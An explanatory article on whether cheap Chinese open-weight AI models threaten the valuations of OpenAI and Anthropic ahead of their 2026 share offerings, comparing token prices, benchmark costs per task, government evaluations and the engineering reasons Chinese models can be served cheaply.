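# Cheap Chinese AI models and the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic

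## The July 2026 argument and its background

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the summer of 2026, both were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and private investors had recently valued each at more than $850 billion. Over the same months, business customers complained about their AI bills, and some began sending part of their work to models from Chinese companies that charged a fraction of the price. Several journalists concluded that cheap Chinese models threatened both valuations. *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (Constantin, 2026), published by the technology news site The Next Web on 27 July, states that conclusion concisely.

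Constantin drew on two other publications for most of the argument. The account of customers' behavior came from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that firms had spent a year competing over how much AI they could use, known as "tokenmaxxing", and were now looking for the cheapest model that could finish a job, a habit called "thrift-maxxing". According to State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026), the Journal's reporters Angel Au-Yeung, Katherine Bindley and Tina Li found companies keeping their contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic while sending less demanding work to lower-priced models, some of them Chinese. The claim about valuations also comes from the Journal, which Constantin credits in one sentence without estimating the damage or explaining how customers' savings would lower valuations. OODA Loop's *Corporate America Has Suddenly Decided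 to Stop Blowing Money on AI*, a digest of the Journal's report, is just as brief on the point.

The prices came from Fortune, where *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) put the same amount of output at $50 from Anthropic's model Fable and about 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The article covered competition between Chinese and American labs and did not mention the coming share sales. Constantin combined the two reports and added her own judgement that firms' turn to substitutes was a far bigger problem for OpenAI and Anthropic than their first response to high bills, which was to ration staff use. A firm that rations use is still a customer and may loosen the limit next quarter, whereas one that switches pays a competitor. In her account, companies were still using American models, but only for the parts of a job that justify the price.

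In May, the CNBC reporter Deirdre Bosa had made much the same case as Constantin. According to Shopifreaks' *CNBC's Deirdre Bosa argues cheap Chinese AI could derail OpenAI* (2026), Bosa argued that the expected valuations assumed the labs would keep both their market share and their pricing power. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warned, nine days before Constantin, that America's most prestigious models might become expensive niche products.

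### How AI companies charge for their models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Constantin writes in her headline that the $50 buys "a million words", which overstates the quantity by a third, but her text is correct. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. The developer pays for training before it has sold anything, while inference uses chip time and electricity with every request.

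Companies that charge for AI models by use publish prices per million tokens. They set one rate for input, the text that the model reads, and a higher one for output, the text that it writes. They often set a third, much lower rate for input stored from an earlier request. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, at $5 for input, $30 for output and 50 cents for stored input. If an employee has Sol read 20,000 tokens of documents and write a 2,000-token summary, the reading costs 10 cents and the writing costs 6 cents. That is cheap enough to ignore, but an agent (a program in which the model works through a task in many steps, with little supervision) may send twenty such requests for one task, which would cost $3.20 without the lower rate for stored input.

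The alternative is a subscription, a flat monthly fee with some limit on use. Morales (2026) reported in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cover heavy use worth as much as $14,000 at per-token prices. Large firms often get a discount on published prices by committing to spend millions of dollars a year, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*.

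OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are closed, so customers can use them only through the maker or a seller it has authorised. Most of the Chinese models discussed here are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters (the "weights") and, with enough hardware, run or modify the model. Journalists often call such models open source, but Dubach points out in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that open source usually includes the training code and data as well. Because anyone can run an open-weight model, its developer has no monopoly on selling it. An American hosting company can offer a Chinese model on American machines without having to recover research costs through its price.

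### The companies and their valuations

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, its last private valuation before the July argument. Anthropic overtook it in May, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. A private valuation applies the price that a few investors pay for new shares to the whole company. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the stock market sets the price every trading day. Before an American IPO, the company files an S-1, a document containing its accounts and a list of its risks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

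Anthropic announced at the start of June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, but had not yet set the number of shares or the price. OpenAI also filed confidentially in the same period, hoping for a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Because the filings were confidential, only the companies, their advisers and the regulator could read the accounts in July. Journalists relied on leaks, investor briefings and customers' anecdotes.

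Four Chinese companies come up repeatedly. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory attached to a hedge fund, startled the industry in early 2025 with models that matched American ones on what it described as a tiny training budget. It released its V4 series in April 2026. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a Beijing start-up that had recently listed its shares. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, reports that the market at times valued it above $127 billion, on revenue of $106 million the year before. Moonshot, also in Beijing, was founded in 2023 and makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models and, Gordon notes, is one of Moonshot's backers.

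### The bills of spring 2026

Customers became interested in these companies because AI was costing them more than they had expected. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reported in late May that Microsoft had cancelled most of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, partly because of cost. It also reported that a client of one AI consultant had spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to set usage limits. Uber used up its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, according to Semafor's *Companies evaluate aggressive AI spending as costs pile up* (2026). Even modest use adds up at a big firm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave the example of 20,000 developers at $200 a month each, which comes to an unbudgeted $4 million a month.

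Customers' total spending rose even though tokens became cheaper, so rising list prices were not the main cause. State of AI cites data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, which put the average price of a million tokens at about $2.50, down from roughly $10 a year earlier. At a quarter of the old price, spending can rise only if customers use more than four times as many tokens. Agents account for much of that growth, since each task sets off a chain of requests and the model rereads its accumulated material at every step. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, names the move from flat subscriptions to per-token charges as the other cause. Anthropic made that move for business customers in April and also stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on its flat-rate plans.

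Firms responded with caps. Uber introduced tiers of access that start near $1,500 per user per month, and Meta limited its employees' use. It is less clear how far the discontent spread beyond such companies. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large firms and found that AI had saved them much less than they had projected, yet most planned to spend more. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) observed that the loudest complaints came from early adopters, while most of the economy had barely started. The customers' bills are also the labs' revenue, which complicates the July argument. The same surge that alarmed finance departments had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion in January to an expected $50 billion by the end of July.

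### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese releases then widened the choice of suppliers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, days after US officials had briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's most powerful models. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI, Anthropic Speed Toward IPOs Amid Growing Scrutiny of Token Payments* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2 among the ten best language models and that another ranking, Code Arena, placed it second for web development. The article put its price at a quarter to a sixth of that of leading models. Harpreet Arora of Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web applications, told Quartz (2026) that no other model the company tracked in 2026 had spread as fast among developers.

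Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights on 27 July, the day Constantin's article appeared. By the company's count, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model to date; DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, less than a third of Fable 5's price but some seventeen times DeepSeek's. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) put that price closer to those of Anthropic's mid-range models than to the usual low prices of Chinese models. K3 mattered for its quality, since DeepSeek and Z.ai had already shown that a Chinese model could be cheap. Moonshot described K3 as competitive with Fable 5, months before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese model to reach that level.

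That description is somewhat exaggerated. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot's published tests show K3 generally ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but behind Fable 5 and, on some tests, behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Gordon reported that Arena, which independently compares models, ranked K3 as the best available. Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, specify that K3 led Arena's table for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models still lagged the American leaders across the full range of abilities.

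K3's weights are free, but running the model is expensive. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) estimated that the most capable version needs a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars, so most firms would still buy it by the token, from Moonshot or a hosting company. Demand was so strong that Moonshot had to temporarily suspend new subscriptions.

### The four links of the argument

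The argument linking cheap Chinese models to lower valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic has four steps. Chinese models cost less; customers therefore move work to them; OpenAI and Anthropic lose sales, or cut prices to keep them and lose margin; and investors then pay less for the two companies. Each step depends on the one before it, so the argument fails if any step is wrong.

Customers want finished work, so the price gap has to hold for the full cost of producing it. A model with a low list price can lose its advantage if its outputs are very long, if it needs several attempts, or if an employee has to check the result. State of AI also includes costs that don't appear on the AI invoice, such as security reviews and engineers' time. The gap also has to last, and people in the industry disagreed about whether it would. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap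 Chinese models* (2026), one interviewee expected American labs to respond competitively, while another, Gordner of the start-up Comment.io, thought that pressure to show a profit before the IPOs might force them to charge more.

For work to move to cheap Chinese models, much of it must be routine enough for a weaker model. The July reports were fairly persuasive on this point. The Philadelphia Inquirer's source saw companies using Anthropic's expensive Opus model to write emails. Switching must also be easy. State of AI contends that choosing a model was an architectural commitment two years earlier and had since become closer to a routing decision, though security worries, politics or a customer's own clients could still prevent a switch. Finally, the work must be work that would otherwise go to OpenAI or Anthropic. A firm that has DeepSeek read a million old documents it would never have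 paid Anthropic to read adds to Chinese usage without taking business from either company.

Losing work to Chinese models lowers an American lab's sales only if the loss is larger than the growth in its customers' use. If a firm that bought all its tokens from the lab moves 60 per cent of them to a Chinese model while its total use triples, the lab keeps 40 per cent of three times the old volume, and at unchanged prices its sales to that firm rise by a fifth. Margins are more vulnerable than sales. If a lab charges $10 for work that costs it $6 to deliver and then cuts the price to $8 to keep the customer, its profit on that work falls by half. Anthropic had little room to cut prices. It expected an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and with volumes and costs unchanged, a fall of little more than 5 per cent in its average price would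 have erased the profit. A price cut that brought in enough new work could make up the loss.

How much cheap Chinese models should affect the valuations depends on what investors had already assumed. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation was about 22 times its annualised revenue (the expected second-quarter figure multiplied by four). Investors who pay that much are paying mainly for sales and profits in later years. If they had allowed for falling prices and the loss of routine work, news of either should change the valuation little. But if they had counted on constant market share and pricing power, as Bosa believed, the company could lose value even while its sales grew, because they would be growing more slowly than investors had expected. In July neither company's shares were publicly traded yet, and outsiders could only guess which of these assumptions the private investors had made.

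## What $50 and 87 cents measure

The two prices Gordon compared are for a million output tokens. A million words, the quantity in Constantin's headline, would have cost about $67 from Anthropic and $1.16 from DeepSeek. The ratio, which her argument rests on, is still about 57 to 1. It depends heavily on the Chinese model chosen. Gordon also gave prices for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which are much closer to Anthropic's.

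| Model (July 2026) | Maker | Per million output tokens | Per million words | Fable's price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50.00 | $66.67 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $15.00 | $20.00 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $4.40 | $5.87 | 11 |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | $0.87 | $1.16 | 57 |

A customer who moved from Fable to K3, the Chinese model nearest to it in ability, would have saved 70 per cent on output. Saving 98 per cent would have required moving to V4-Pro, which is less capable than K3.

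### A flagship against a budget model

Fable is Anthropic's most capable and most expensive model on sale to the general public. On the product page for the latest version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic recommends that customers start with a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for most everyday coding and knowledge work. V4-Pro is the larger of DeepSeek's two main models, but it scored well below Fable on independent tests in July. Its natural competitors were the small models that American companies also sell.

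OpenAI's price list shows how much of the gap comes from the class of model. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna, its smallest model of the same generation. That 100-to-1 price ratio within one American company is larger than the ratio between Fable and DeepSeek.

The 87 cents was also fairly new when Gordon reported it. DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April at $3.48, then ran a promotion at 75 per cent off. CodeGrit's *A discount that stayed* quotes DeepSeek's notice making the discount permanent from the end of May. The same cut brought input down to 43.5 cents and stored input down to about a third of a cent. DeepSeek had raised all three prices again by early September, so the July comparison used a price near V4-Pro's lowest.

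### Prices in the autumn of 2026

Since July, Anthropic's price has fallen and DeepSeek's has risen. The table gives the makers' own prices in dollars per million tokens. OpenAI's prices are from late September, before it released GPT-6.2 in November, and DeepSeek's are from early September, as listed in its *Models & Pricing*. The table shows launch prices for the other two Chinese models, which Artificial Analysis recorded in its July 2026 note on Kimi K3 and in *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

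| Model | Input | Stored input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | 1.32 | 0.044 | 3.96 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | 0.22 | 0.007 | 0.66 |
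| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak | 0.44 | 0.014 | 1.32 |

At these prices, Fable's output costs about 20 times as much as V4-Pro's at the off-peak rate and about 10 times as much at the peak rate. DeepSeek's peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. Those are working hours in Beijing, so an American office pays the off-peak rate during its own working day.

Sorted by price, the American and Chinese models in the table are mixed together. OpenAI's Luna has the cheapest output. It is cheaper than even V4-Flash, DeepSeek's small model, except on stored input outside peak hours, when DeepSeek charges slightly less. Kimi K3 costs the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older mid-range model from Anthropic: $3 for input, 30 cents for stored input and $15 for output.

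One model can also have several list prices. OpenAI doubles Astra's input price for very long prompts and raises its output price by half. Anthropic adds 10 per cent to run a request on machines in the United States, and charges double for a faster version of Fable 5.2.

### From tokens to finished jobs

A firm can estimate the full cost of a finished job as follows:

Cost per finished job = (input tokens × input price + stored tokens × stored-input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ success rate + cost of checking

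The part in brackets is the cost of one attempt. Dividing it by the success rate accounts for repeated attempts. If each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results, a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time needs 1.11 attempts on average, and one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time needs 1.67. The last term is the total cost of checking the results of all the attempts.

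Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that Fable uses 20,000 output tokens to attempt a job and succeeds nine times in ten, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 80,000 and succeeds six times in ten. At July's output prices, and ignoring input, one attempt costs $1.00 with Fable and 7 cents with V4-Pro. Including repeats after failures, a finished job costs on average $1.11 with Fable and just under 12 cents with V4-Pro. Fable is then about 10 times as expensive per finished job, compared with 57 times per token, mostly because V4-Pro's output is longer.

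The cost of checking can reverse that. If an employee who costs the firm $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, the job costs $6.67 with Fable and $8.45 with V4-Pro, because V4-Pro produces more failed attempts to read. On these assumptions, the two models cost the same when checking takes a little under two minutes per attempt. Cheap models therefore suit work that a program can check, such as code with a good set of tests, and work where an occasional error does little harm. The token price hardly matters when a lawyer has to read every draft.

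Stored input favours DeepSeek, but the headline prices exclude it. It matters most for agents, which may read far more than they write. Anthropic cut Fable's price for stored input by 75 per cent to 25 cents in September, so it charged $1 in July. DeepSeek charged 0.36 cents, a gap of about 276 to 1. If both models in the example also reread a million stored tokens per attempt, the finished job costs $2.22 with Fable and 12 cents with V4-Pro, which widens the gap again to 18 to 1.

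The assumption about repeats is the weakest part of the formula. A weaker model can't do some tasks no matter how many times it tries. For those, the customer pays for the failed attempts and then for the stronger model as well.

### What the same tasks cost

Artificial Analysis has measured the bracketed part of the formula. It gives every model the same tests, which range from science questions and programming to office work with many files, and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. It also reports an average cost per task, weighted across the tests. This figure has included the cost of stored input since a revision announced in June 2026. Because the average counts failed tasks as well as successful ones, a model can look cheap even if it fails often, so the cost has to be read together with the score.

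The figures below come from the firm's note on Kimi K3 and from *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), both dated 17 July, ten days before Constantin's article.

| Model | Country | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | 54 | $0.31 |
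| GLM-5.2 | China | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | US | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | US | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | 44 | $0.04 |

The measured cost gap between Fable and V4-Pro was about 69 to 1, slightly wider than the gap in list prices. DeepSeek's 4 cents is a rounded figure, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 60 to nearly 80. The invented example above was too unfavorable to DeepSeek, at least for tests like these. Dividing each cost by its score, as if the scores were success rates (they are not), still leaves a gap of about 50 to 1. The raw cost gap was wider in one group of tests, on business strategy and operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports $3.48 a task for Fable and 3 cents for V4-Pro in that group, with Fable 12 points ahead.

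The Chinese models look less cheap next to American models of similar quality. Kimi K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its average task cost only a tenth less, and Sol scored two points higher. Two American models matched GLM-5.2's score for less money. One of them, Luna, cost about a third less per task, even though its output then cost $6 per million tokens against GLM-5.2's $4.40. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, scored three points more than GLM-5.2 at almost the same cost. In July, a customer could replace Fable with something nearly as good and much cheaper without buying from a Chinese company. Only V4-Pro had no American model close to its cost, and it had the lowest score in the table, seven points below the next model.

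OpenAI and DeepSeek then traded the lead among low-priced models for several weeks. On 31 July 2026, a day after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, Artificial Analysis tested an updated V4-Flash that scored 50 to Luna's 51 and still cost about 60 per cent less per task. The firm attributed much of the cost difference to DeepSeek's discount of roughly 98 per cent on stored input, compared with 90 per cent at most of the industry. After DeepSeek updated V4-Pro in August and changed its prices, Luna was the cheaper of the two nearly equal models, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI.

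In September Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of the index, with ten tests. Scores fell across the board, so they can't be compared with July's. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* lists a score of 53 for Fable 5.1, the version then on sale, and 31 for the April version of V4-Pro. The average task cost $7.63 with Fable, about 64 times as much as the 12 cents it cost with V4-Pro at the old 87-cent price. The whole set of tests cost $13,129 to run on Fable and $277 on V4-Pro. V4-Pro also wrote less than Fable on the average task, 49,000 tokens against 78,000, so the common complaint that cheap models lose their price advantage by writing long answers doesn't apply to this pair.

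The quality gap looks larger on the harder tests. Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 by three points in July and Fable 5.1 by nine in *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Kimi K3*. GLM-5.2's gap grew from nine points to 19 in *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*, where it scored 34 points at 96 cents a task. Part of the increase comes from improvements to Fable and part from harder questions, but the scores alone don't show how much comes from each.

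The cost of a task also depends on how long the customer lets the model think. Most of the leading models have an effort setting, and Artificial Analysis usually quotes results for the highest. Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most expensive model, scored 47 at $2.37 a task on its lowest setting. Kimi K3, the best-known Chinese challenger, scored 44 at $2.00 a task at full effort. Fable 5.1 therefore cost 37 cents more per task, even though its output price is more than three times as high. Anthropic's Opus 5 cost $1.10 a task at low effort, according to *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, though it would have scored below the 51 points it reached at full effort.

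Cost per task can also differ between models with the same list price. Two American models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both charged $10 for input and $50 for output, and both scored 53. Artificial Analysis found in September 2026 that Astra cost $3.26 a task and Fable $7.63, because Astra wrote about a third as many tokens. By the firm's count of 1 September 2026, Fable 5.1 also cost 20 per cent more per task than Fable 5, although the only change in list price was a cut for stored input.

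DeepSeek has since produced a stronger cheap model, V4.1 Flash. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, another of the firm's comparisons, puts it one point ahead of Grok 4.5, at 27 cents a task against $1.04. V4.1 Flash was much better at automating business workflows and using a computer's command line, while Grok did better on a test that penalises made-up facts.

DeepSeek has kept a cost advantage over some American models of its own class, while Moonshot and Z.ai mostly have not. In November Artificial Analysis found that, over most of the range of scores, no other company's model scored as high as OpenAI's new models for less money. Lower in the range, the cheapest model to score 36 also came from an American company, Meta, according to the firm's figures on 9 November 2026.

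### Long office tasks

Index averages don't show what happens on long jobs, the ones that run up large bills. Artificial Analysis built a separate test, AA-Briefcase, around office projects with thousands of source files. The model must produce a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design mock-up, and the firm rates the results for correctness, analysis and presentation. It combines these ratings into an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players.

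Kimi K3 came second only to Fable 5 on this test when Artificial Analysis ran it in July 2026, scoring 1543 points to Fable's 1574. On the usual chess rating scale, that gap means Fable would win about 54 of every 100 comparisons. K3 averaged 83 turns and 120,000 output tokens per task, and took 56 minutes, about two and a half times as long as Fable. Each task cost $10.57, more than with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost $22.30 per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The best Chinese model therefore did nearly as well as Fable on long office work for about half the cost, though a customer comparing output prices would have expected to pay less than a third as much.

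K3's predecessor, K2.6, cost about a tenth as much per task. Moonshot nearly quadrupled the output price, from $4 to $15, and K3 wrote almost three times as many tokens, which together account for the whole increase. K2.6 was also much weaker, with a rating of 816, so with K3 Moonshot closed most of the quality gap but gave up most of its price advantage.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. It is not neutral between American and Chinese companies. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models performed worse and were less cost-effective, according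 to Longterm Wiki's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

By spring 2026 the result on cost had reversed. In April, CAISI tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks in advance, ran the model on chips it rented, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. For the cost comparison, it looked for an American model that was about as good as V4-Pro and at most slightly more expensive per token. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini qualified. CAISI then compared the full cost of the tasks that both models had solved, on the seven benchmarks where it could.

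V4-Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above. However, CAISI used the launch price of $3.48, and DeepSeek soon cut all three of its prices to exactly a quarter of their launch level. At the prices Gordon quoted in July, the same runs would have been 65 to 88 per cent cheaper with V4-Pro on all seven benchmarks. That is a big advantage over a comparable American model, roughly three to one at the smallest and eight to one at the largest, but it is far less than 57 to 1, and DeepSeek's later price increases reduced it.

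CAISI estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek itself had reported that the model was about level with models only two months old. The gap varied widely between tests. On three sets of competition mathematics, V4-Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent, within three points of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. It was also fairly close on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, scoring 74 per cent to GPT-5.5's 81. It scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another language, and 32 per cent to 71 on hard cybersecurity puzzles.

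In the formula, the bug-fixing scores would narrow a price gap by less than a tenth, while the cybersecurity scores would cut it by more than half. Neither would come near closing a gap of 57 to 1. The tests where V4-Pro kept up were mostly public, so DeepSeek could have trained towards them, deliberately or not. A firm's own code resembles PortBench in that the model hasn't seen it before.

CAISI has published less about Moonshot's models, and nothing on what they cost to run. In November 2025 it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 only for hacking ability, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the attack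 in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven.

The test is a rare measurement of how often a model completes a long chain of steps in which one mistake can end the run. Few firms buy a model to break into networks, but much agent work involves similar chains of steps. A model that succeeds once in ten tries needs, on average, seven times as many attempts per success as one that succeeds seven times in ten. If each attempt used the same number of tokens, the less reliable model would be cheaper per success only if its price per token were less than a seventh of the other's. K3's output price in July was a little under a third of Fable's.

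## Why Chinese models can be sold for less

The price of a token has to cover its serving cost, which is the cost of producing it with a trained model. The rest goes towards research and training, other overheads and profit. A Chinese lab may therefore charge less because it produces tokens efficiently, because investors are paying for its research, or because it accepts less profit. The reason matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because low prices tend to last longer when they come from efficient production than when they depend on investors continuing to subsidize them.

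### What it costs to produce a token

Serving cost depends on two quantities:

Serving cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour, including electricity, and produces 10,000 tokens a second. That is 36 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about 56 cents. Software that doubles the output halves the cost per token. A server that is idle half the time costs nearly as much to run as a busy one, so its cost per token nearly doubles.

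The research firm SemiAnalysis measures how many tokens different chips can produce with open-weight models. Its *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts a large cloud company's cost of owning and running one Nvidia GB300 chip at $2.31 an hour, and its cost for a million tokens from DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 6.5 cents. Those figures imply that each chip handles about 9,900 tokens a second. Most of those are input, which is much cheaper to process than output. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) gives a cost of 15.6 cents per million tokens for output alone on the same chip. DeepSeek was charging 87 cents at the time. Both cost figures are for the newest hardware running at full load, so most sellers will have higher costs.

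The 6.5 cents applies when each user receives 64 tokens a second. At 157 tokens a second, the same chip costs about ten times as much per token. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve many users at once. Serving fewer users at once makes each answer arrive sooner, but it spreads the cost of each fetch over fewer tokens.

Software for running V4 also improved quickly after DeepSeek released the model's weights. Shan and colleagues found that after six weeks, the same Nvidia B200 hardware produced about 1.7 times as many tokens per unit of electricity. Most of the improvements went into free software that any hosting company can use.

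### Getting more tokens from each chip

A conventional model uses all its parameters to compute each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few that score highest and combines their results. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, or about 3 per cent. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion for K3, which runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token. The amount of arithmetic per token grows with the number of parameters used, so K3 needs roughly twice as much as V4-Pro.

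The hardware still has to hold all the experts in memory, because the next token may need any of them. Each expert also needs a steady flow of requests to keep its chips busy. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore cheapest to run on large clusters with many users. In its launch post for K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Few firms could keep such a cluster busy with requests from their own staff.

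DeepSeek also made long texts cheaper to process. Attention is the part of a model that relates each new token to the earlier ones. For every earlier token, the model stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, in what engineers call the KV cache. A standard model consults the whole cache each time it writes a token, and with very long texts this becomes the main bottleneck. V4 alternates between two kinds of attention that shrink the work:

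- Compressed sparse attention merges each short run of tokens into one entry, scores the entries for relevance and consults only the best.
- Heavily compressed attention merges much longer runs and consults every entry, since few are left.

Both keep the most recent tokens unmerged, because those usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much cache. A smaller cache lets one chip hold more long conversations at once. It also makes old input cheaper to store, which helps explain how DeepSeek can charge so little for it.

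Moonshot instead replaced standard attention in 69 of K3's 93 layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each token. In those layers, the computation needed to write the next token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The other 24 layers use full attention, which can still look up individual earlier tokens. According to SemiAnalysis' page on K3, Moonshot says the change makes writing up to 6.3 times faster with a million tokens of context.

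DeepSeek and Moonshot also store most parameters at low precision. A parameter commonly takes up 16 bits, so 1.6 trillion of them fill 3.2 terabytes. At four bits, which DeepSeek uses for V4's experts, they would fill 0.8 terabytes. The model then fits on fewer chips, and each fetch from memory moves less data. Such coarse rounding would normally make the answers worse, so both companies simulate it late in training so that the model adapts to it. DeepSeek notes that current chips do arithmetic no faster with four-bit parameters than with eight-bit ones, though future chips could be a third more efficient.

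These techniques explain how V4-Pro can cost so little to run, but they don't give Chinese labs a lasting advantage. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, and American labs can copy them. OpenAI already sells its small model Luna for less than V4-Pro. Anthropic publishes little about Fable's design, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable is less efficient or simply much larger.

### Rival hosts

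Ameya Kanitkar of the AI measurement company Larridin told Gordon that the only costs that matter for a company hosting V4-Pro are "GPUs and energy". Anthropic's price also includes the cost of its research. In theory, hosts selling the same model should undercut one another until the price is close to their costs.

A closed lab charges whatever customers are willing to pay, and would do so even if the model had cost nothing to develop. Research costs don't raise the price by themselves, because the lab has spent the money before the first sale. Anthropic can charge $50 for Fable because nobody else may sell it without permission. If a rival offers something equally good for less, Anthropic has to respond, whether or not it has earned back its research spending.

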